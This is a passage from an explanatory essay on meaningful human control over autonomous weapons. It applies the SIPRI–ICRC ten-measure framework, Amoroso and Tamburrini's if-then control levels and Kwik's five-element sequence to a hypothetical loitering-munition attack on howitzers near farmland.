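The mandate leaves the legal nature of the instrument open. The experts are to develop the instrument and then recommend its legal form, and a binding protocol is among the options, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement, although Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee had backed a call for negotiations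 the month before.

Those 163 states could outvote the others in the General Assembly, but in the CCW a single party can block agreement. The experts therefore could not recommend a binding list of controls on the weapon, the environment and human–machine interaction unless Russia dropped its objection or at least did not insist on it.

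## Using the framework as a checklist, and the judgements it leaves to people

Until states agree on a list of their own, reviewers and planners have to apply the framework themselves. The simplest way is to turn its ten measures into questions about a particular attack. Answering them requires looking at the attack's operational context. Merel Ekelhof warned in an ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), that abstract concepts "are of little use if they ignore the operational context".

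The table does this for the howitzer case. Boulanin and colleagues indicate the stage at which each measure applies, but they do not assign measures to particular people, so the last column is only a suggestion.

| Measure | Question to ask | Evidence that would answer it | Phase | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Target types | What will the munitions attack, and what else fits the profile? | The profile, and trials against the kinds of civilian machine found in the area | Research and development; acquisition | Chief engineer; head of testing |
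| 2. Area and time | How large an area will they search, and for how long? | Mission settings, and trials showing that the munitions keep to them | Deployment | Mission planner |
| 3. Effects | How many strikes can they make, and how far does each warhead endanger people? | Number and type of warheads, blast data, a map of what surrounds possible targets | Deployment | Mission planner |
| 4. Fail-safe mechanism | Do the munitions have one, and what triggers it? | Trials with broken parts, false navigation signals and a jammed link | Research and development; acquisition | Chief engineer; head of testing |
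| 5. Understanding of the place | Who and what is there now, and what could change during the attack? | Dated images, traffic counts, patrol reports | Deployment; use | Intelligence officer |
| 6. Exclusion of protected people and objects | How do the users know that none are in the area? | Observation just before launch and during the search | Deployment; use | Commander |
| 7. Zones, barriers and warnings | Who enforces them, and who might not notice or obey? | Patrol orders, records of broadcasts, counts of people who entered anyway | Deployment; use | Commander |
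| 8. Supervision | Who watches each munition, and what can they see? | Trials that mix bulldozers into the alerts | Acquisition; use | Head of testing; operator |
| 9. Intervention | Does a veto arrive before the strike? | Timed trials with several alerts at once | Acquisition; use | Head of testing; operator |
| 10. Training | Do the users know the weapon's typical mistakes? | Tests on unusual cases, date of the last practice | Deployment | Training officer |

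Testers have to provide much of this evidence before the brigade receives the weapon. If nobody ran the trials, the checklist entry should be "unknown".

### Three kinds of question

Some of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the munitions have a fail-safe mechanism. Others call for a measurement, such as the size of the area or the length of the search, but neither IHL nor the framework sets a threshold. The rest, such as whether an operator really deliberated about a target, can't be measured and call for judgement.

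Most of the measures raise questions of all three kinds. The table gives four examples.

| Measure | Present or absent | Measurable, without a threshold | Matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area and time | Can users set limits? | How many square kilometres and minutes? | Will the planning assumptions hold that long? |
| Fail-safe mechanism | Is there one? | How often does it fail in trials? | Is that rate acceptable above this farmland? |
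| Barriers and warnings | Are there any? | How many vehicles an hour still get in? | Is the remaining danger acceptable? |
| Supervision | Is someone watching? | How many seconds pass between alert and strike? | Was the deliberation real? |

Yes-or-no questions are the easiest to answer but usually the least informative, since a manufacturer could answer most of those about the weapon from its sales material. Measurements are more useful because planners can compare them and use them to calculate risk. But unless the checklist sets a threshold, any figure is acceptable, whether the area is 50 km² or 500 km². Competent assessors may disagree on matters of judgement, and others can check their work only if they have written down their reasons. An assessor should therefore tick only the yes-or-no questions, give a figure and its source for each measurement, and sign a written explanation of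 each judgement.

### How a completed list can mislead

Suppose the brigade fills in the list an hour before launch. It enters howitzers as the target type, a search area of 50 km², a search time of 30 minutes, four warheads, a self-destruct mechanism and that morning's aerial images. It enters "30 minutes" again for the exclusion of civilians, since a short search gives them little time to arrive, and the boundary of the search area for zones and barriers. It names an operator, confirms that the munitions accept a veto and attaches the training certificates.

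Every row now has an entry. But if the link takes 20 seconds to carry an alert and a veto, no veto can arrive in the 12 seconds before a strike, and the chance of an attack on a civilian machine is still 38%, the same as with no operator.

An assessor can easily list the same time limit twice, because the first two types of control overlap. The assessor can find such duplicates by deleting one entry at a time and checking whether the estimated risk changes. Deleting the second "30 minutes" changes nothing, because the munitions still stop after half an hour. A checkpoint that turns back half the traffic should be listed separately, because the risk would rise without it.

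A person who has a veto button but no time to think does not exercise substantive control, even if the specification includes a veto. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, argued the same of a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness".

More time would not be enough for an operator who misunderstands the system. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), an article by Kwik, repeats a famous story about a neural network that seemed to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones but was distinguishing cloudy skies from sunny ones. The story may not be true, but it illustrates how an operator could pass every exercise without learning what the software responds to. The checklist's row on training therefore needs better evidence than a certificate.

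A third mistake is to count planning as control during use. An assessor might fill in the supervision row with "commander approved the search area", which describes a decision made before launch. The Dutch government has argued for a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this may work to some extent for targets that planners already know about and can map. They consider it largely unhelpful when the weapon has to find the targets. They single out weapons that loiter, because the conditions that justified the launch may change during the search.

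In a defence of the planning view quoted in Kwik's article, van den Boogaard and Roorda call the commander's decision to use a particular weapon in a particular context "the ultimate failsafe". They think that being fully able to decide on its use can make up for not understanding its possible effects. This holds if the commander refuses to launch because of that lack of understanding, but if the commander launches anyway, having been free to refuse does not protect a bulldozer driver.

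### The warning against technical criteria

Writing thresholds into the list would be an obvious remedy for these mistakes, but Boulanin and colleagues give conflicting signals about whether to do so. In their fourth recommendation, they warn that it "may be difficult, and perhaps counterproductive" to put criteria for human control into technical detail. In their fifth, they want engineers to set technical parameters for human control during development. They also want testing, certification, user trials and legal review to assess each weapon against human control criteria, and testers need a threshold to decide whether a weapon passes.

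The two recommendations are compatible if they apply to different documents. The fourth concerns international rules, standards and guidance, which have to cover many weapons and places. The fifth concerns the assessment of one weapon designed with particular uses in mind. Boulanin and colleagues do not explain the word "counterproductive", but one possible reason for it is that an international limit of, say, 30 minutes would be far too loose for a busy road and needlessly strict for a desert. Where 0.5 civilian vehicles arrive an hour, a 30-minute search has a 22% chance of meeting at least one. The chance would reach 22% after 15 seconds on a road with 60 vehicles an hour, and after 25 hours in a desert with one vehicle every hundred hours.

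A limit can also be treated as permission. If a treaty allowed 30 minutes, the brigade could cite that limit to defend a plan with a 38% risk, and designers would have little reason to build weapons that needed only ten minutes.

The argument for thresholds is that nobody can breach a standard that has no content. Kwik's article quotes Horowitz and Scharre's warning that meaningful human control could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase", and adds that claims about what the law requires remain unfalsifiable until someone specifies what control consists of. Supporters left the concept open on purpose, and Moyes described it as a space for discussion and negotiation. This vagueness helped bring states into the discussions, but it does not help anyone testing a weapon. The United States, however, told the GGE in 2018 that no fixed level of human judgement should apply to every context.

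A workable compromise would be to fix the procedure internationally and leave the figures to each assessment. The reviewer of the munitions would write down a risk limit, and the reasons for it, before seeing any results. Suppose the limit is 5% with the link lost. The brigade's best plan, with half the area and better software, has a risk of 6% and fails. The brigade can then improve the plan, or someone senior can raise the limit and sign for the change. A reviewer could still set a lax limit at the outset, but others could see it and object.

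### How certain, and how much harm

The reviewer who chooses that mark has to decide what "reasonable certainty" means, and several things make that harder than picking a percentage.

A risk that looks small for a single attack can be large across a campaign. If the brigade launches ten attacks, each with a 6% risk, the chance of at least one strike on a civilian machine is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. Users assess each attack separately, so all ten could pass despite that combined risk. Someone above the brigade would have to assess the total, and none of the ten measures assigns that job to anyone.

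An assessor has to weigh how well-founded an estimated error rate is, as well as how low it is. A perfect record over ten trials is weaker evidence of reliability than one or two errors in 600.

The rule on precautions also requires users to compare the means available to them, so a 6% risk is hard to defend if a piloted drone could destroy the same howitzers with a 2% risk. It is easier to defend if the only other option is an artillery barrage across the fields. But a weapon's effects may not be reasonably certain even if it is the best option available, so if every option is bad, the brigade may have to wait.

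People must judge separately whether the expected harm to civilians near a lawful target is excessive. Suppose planners think each of four strikes has a one-in-ten chance of catching a farm worker within reach of the warhead, so the expected number of deaths is 0.4. While the howitzers are shelling the brigade, most commanders would probably not call that excessive for destroying all four. If the howitzers have run out of ammunition and are withdrawing for good, the military advantage is smaller and the same 0.4 might be excessive, even though the munitions and the farmland are identical.

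Averages also hide differences that many people think important. A one-in-ten chance of killing one person and a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing ten people both average 0.1 deaths, and the rule on proportionality contains no formula for choosing between them. A checklist can require the commander to record the estimated harm, the expected advantage and the reasons for accepting that harm for that advantage. The commander still has to make the decision, and may be wrong even after recording careful reasons.

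### Whose judgement counts

Each person listed in the last column of the checklist can be right about their own row while nobody considers the whole attack. Suppose ten people each sign one row, each is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so if the attack's safety depends on every row, there is about a 40% chance that something is wrong.

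In their chapter on military operations, Boulanin and colleagues recommend spreading decisions across several people as a safeguard, so that the operator is not the only decision-maker. But in their chapter on ethics, they warn that distributed control may weaken moral responsibility.

Others disagree about whose judgement matters most, and when. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* recommends tracing human judgement throughout a weapon's life cycle, which would include the judgement of the engineer who designed a howitzer. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on military teams of people and machines, describes control as emerging from a whole system, with several people exercising it at different moments. Kwik's article concentrates on the "Deployer", the person who makes the final decision to use the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini, citing Estonia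 and Finland, treat the last interaction between a person and the weapon before it applies force as the most critical point.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they address different needs. After a munition hits a bulldozer, an investigator has to ask the engineer why the profile failed. Before the launch, someone has to judge whether the combined controls are good enough, and only a person who can refuse to launch can do that. That person should sign the completed list as a whole, in addition to the signatures on each row.

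People can also disagree during the attack. The commander may be sure that a vehicle is a howitzer while the operator, seeing it from a different angle, has doubts. The brigade could require both to agree to a strike but allow either to stop one. A mistaken veto may let the howitzer keep firing, but if the munition can resume circling, the brigade gets another chance to strike, whereas it cannot undo a mistaken strike.

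### Wrong, unlawful or merely unwise

A weapon could satisfy all ten measures and many people would still think nobody should use it. For example, a munition might attack enemy soldiers in a remote valley with no civilians, search for ten minutes, carry one small warhead, destroy itself if it strays, and have a trained operator with plenty of time to veto a strike. Using it this way would avoid most of the ordinary objections, but not the earlier objection to letting sensor data select a person for death.

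Boulanin and colleagues leave open whether vetoing, or even approving, a machine-generated course of action engages a person enough in a decision to kill. If it does not, giving the operator a few more seconds of warning will not help. The ten measures specify how to control an autonomous weapon, so an assessor has to ask whether the weapon should be autonomous at all before filling in the checklist.

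The Martens Clause gives that ethical question some legal basis. The clause dates from 1899 and now appears in Protocol I. It says that where no treaty applies, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants. Boulanin and colleagues cite the ICRC's view that the clause prevents people from assuming that whatever treaties do not prohibit is allowed. An assessor therefore cannot dismiss the objection simply because no treaty names the weapon. But the clause does not by itself show that the munition in the valley is illegal, because governments disagree about what public conscience demands.

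Disagreement about the measures is less dramatic but more common. An attack without live supervision is unlawful if IHL requires that supervision, but a commander under fire may drop it if it is only prudent. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that states take the legal obligations one at a time and discuss what each means in practice for a weapon that selects its own targets.

The answer depends partly on the attack, because the rule on precautions requires users to do whatever is feasible. A measure that no rule names can become obligatory if users could easily take it and it would spare civilians. If the brigade can lengthen the operator's warning from 12 seconds to 27 by changing a setting, it is hard to see how leaving it unchanged would satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. If the munitions lack that setting, the longer warning is not feasible that morning, and the question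 becomes whether the state should have bought them.

An assessor can make the dispute visible by recording, for each measure the users omit, whether they consider it legally optional or practically impossible. These claims need different evidence, and a lawyer can examine the legal claim while an engineer examines the practical one.

### Amoroso and Tamburrini's if-then rules

Amoroso and Tamburrini try to settle in advance how much human control each kind of attack requires. They reject a single formula for all weapons because they think any such formula is either too permissive or too restrictive. Each of their rules has an "if" part, which describes the attack, and a "then" part, which sets the minimum level of control.

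The "if" part covers three groups of properties. "What" properties include whether the weapon is used to attack or defend, whether its targets are already known, and whether people are inside them. "Where" properties describe the surroundings, above all whether civilians are present. "How" properties include loitering, learning and operating in swarms, all of which can make a weapon less predictable.

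The "then" part uses five levels, adapted from work by Noel Sharkey. L1 to L4 match the four types of deliberation described earlier: a person chooses every target (L1), chooses from a list (L2), approves a target (L3) or can veto one (L4). At L5, the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human involvement.

The default is L1 or L2, but states could agree on exceptions, which they would write down as specific rules. The scheme gives the following results for the earlier cases.

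| Attack | Relevant properties | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A headquarters whose position planners already know | Known target | L3 |
| A ship defending itself against missiles | Defence of a crewed vessel | L4 |
| Howitzers on farmland | Unknown positions, crews inside, civilians nearby, loitering | L1 or L2 |
| A roadside weapon that nobody supervises for thirty days | No human involvement after activation | Prohibited, because it is L5 |

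On farmland, the rules would forbid an arrangement in which the munition dives unless the operator stops it. The operator would have to choose each howitzer from the video or from a list. L1 to L3 amount to remote control if the operator deliberates, so the scheme allows true autonomy mainly for defending ships, vehicles and bases.

This fills the largest gap in the checklist. With these rules, a reviewer can look up whether an operator's veto is enough for the howitzer attack, which the SIPRI–ICRC framework leaves open to argument. The levels are also thresholds that need no figures, so an inspector could tell from a weapon's settings whether it waits for approval. To keep approval from becoming a formality, Amoroso and Tamburrini would also require displays that present information in terms people understand, and software that can explain why it recommends an attack. They concede that current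 machine learning often can't give such explanations.

The scheme still depends on judgement, mostly about whether the conditions in the "if" part of a rule are met. A program may select the target if a person confirms that no civilians are present, but that confirmation is only as reliable as the latest images. The rules can also conflict. If the howitzers were in an empty desert, the surroundings would permit L3, but Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the use of loitering munitions as a compelling reason for a higher level.

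More human control does not always mean fewer mistakes. The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner by mistake, and the decision to fire was their own. Amoroso and Tamburrini can answer that they want control to stop failures from harming civilians, to make it possible to hold someone responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent decides about human lives. Human control still serves the last two purposes when the person makes a mistake. The greater practical obstacle is that states must agree on the exceptions, and they have struggled to agree on much less.

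### Kwik's sequence for the person who deploys the weapon

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* does not depend on a treaty. Kwik collected statements about human control that NGOs, international organisations, states and scholars made between 2013 and 2021. He gave them equal weight, looked for what they had in common, and arranged the results in the order a commander would need them. The resulting five elements are awareness, "weaponeering", context control, predictability and accountability.

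In the howitzer case, the commander starts with awareness, finding out how the munitions work, what is on the farmland, and how the munitions would react to what is there, including dust, drilling rigs and enemy jamming. The commander then decides whether to use the munitions at all, as part of weaponeering, the military term for matching a weapon to a target. If so, the commander applies context control by reducing the area, shortening the search or keeping an operator on a live link.

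Predictability and accountability result from the earlier steps and need no separate action. A commander who understands the munitions and has limited the attack can predict its effects, and so can answer for them. Afterwards, an assessment of what happened informs the next attack.

This order corrects a weakness of the checklist, whose rows an assessor can complete in any sequence. In Kwik's scheme, a commander who doesn't know about the six machines cannot sensibly choose the search area, so a gap in awareness undermines every later step. The scheme also includes refusal as an explicit step and a review after the attack, neither of which is among the ten measures. Tighter limits can compensate for some ignorance, as when a commander confines a poorly understood weapon to a very small area.

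Kwik also uses the sequence to answer the argument that nobody is accountable for harm done by autonomous weapons, since the programmer is too remote and the commander could not foresee what the machine would do. A commander who learned how the weapon behaves and then launched it over farmland without adequate limits had the knowledge and made the decision that caused the harm. This answer is persuasive when the commander was reckless, but it is less help to the relatives of a tractor driver who dies although the commander did everything properly, since nobody may then be guilty of anything. Ordinary weapons cause such deaths too, but people who worry about the accountability gap fear that autonomous ones will make them more common.

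The scheme is least informative on disputed points, because common elements are easiest to find where people agree. Kwik includes the live link as a form of context control, but he notes that sources disagree about whether it is legally required and leaves the question open. He also leaves for later work how much transparency IHL demands and how much surveillance of the area. In the published peer review of *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a referee called the article excellent but found its author very reluctant to take sides on the real controversies. The referee added that the article might underestimate the "black box" problem of AI, meaning that users cannot see how the software reaches its results. The black box criticism is only partly fair, because the article cites the argument that a weapon too opaque for its user to understand cannot lawfully be used.

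Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out every weapon that acts without further human involvement, which in effect requires a live link. Kwik is more useful to a commander who has no agreed rules and must decide before the howitzers move. A reviewer could use the if-then rules to decide what level of supervision to demand, Kwik's sequence to decide who must know what before the launch, and the ten rows to record the evidence. The reviewer would still have to decide whether a 6% risk is low enough.
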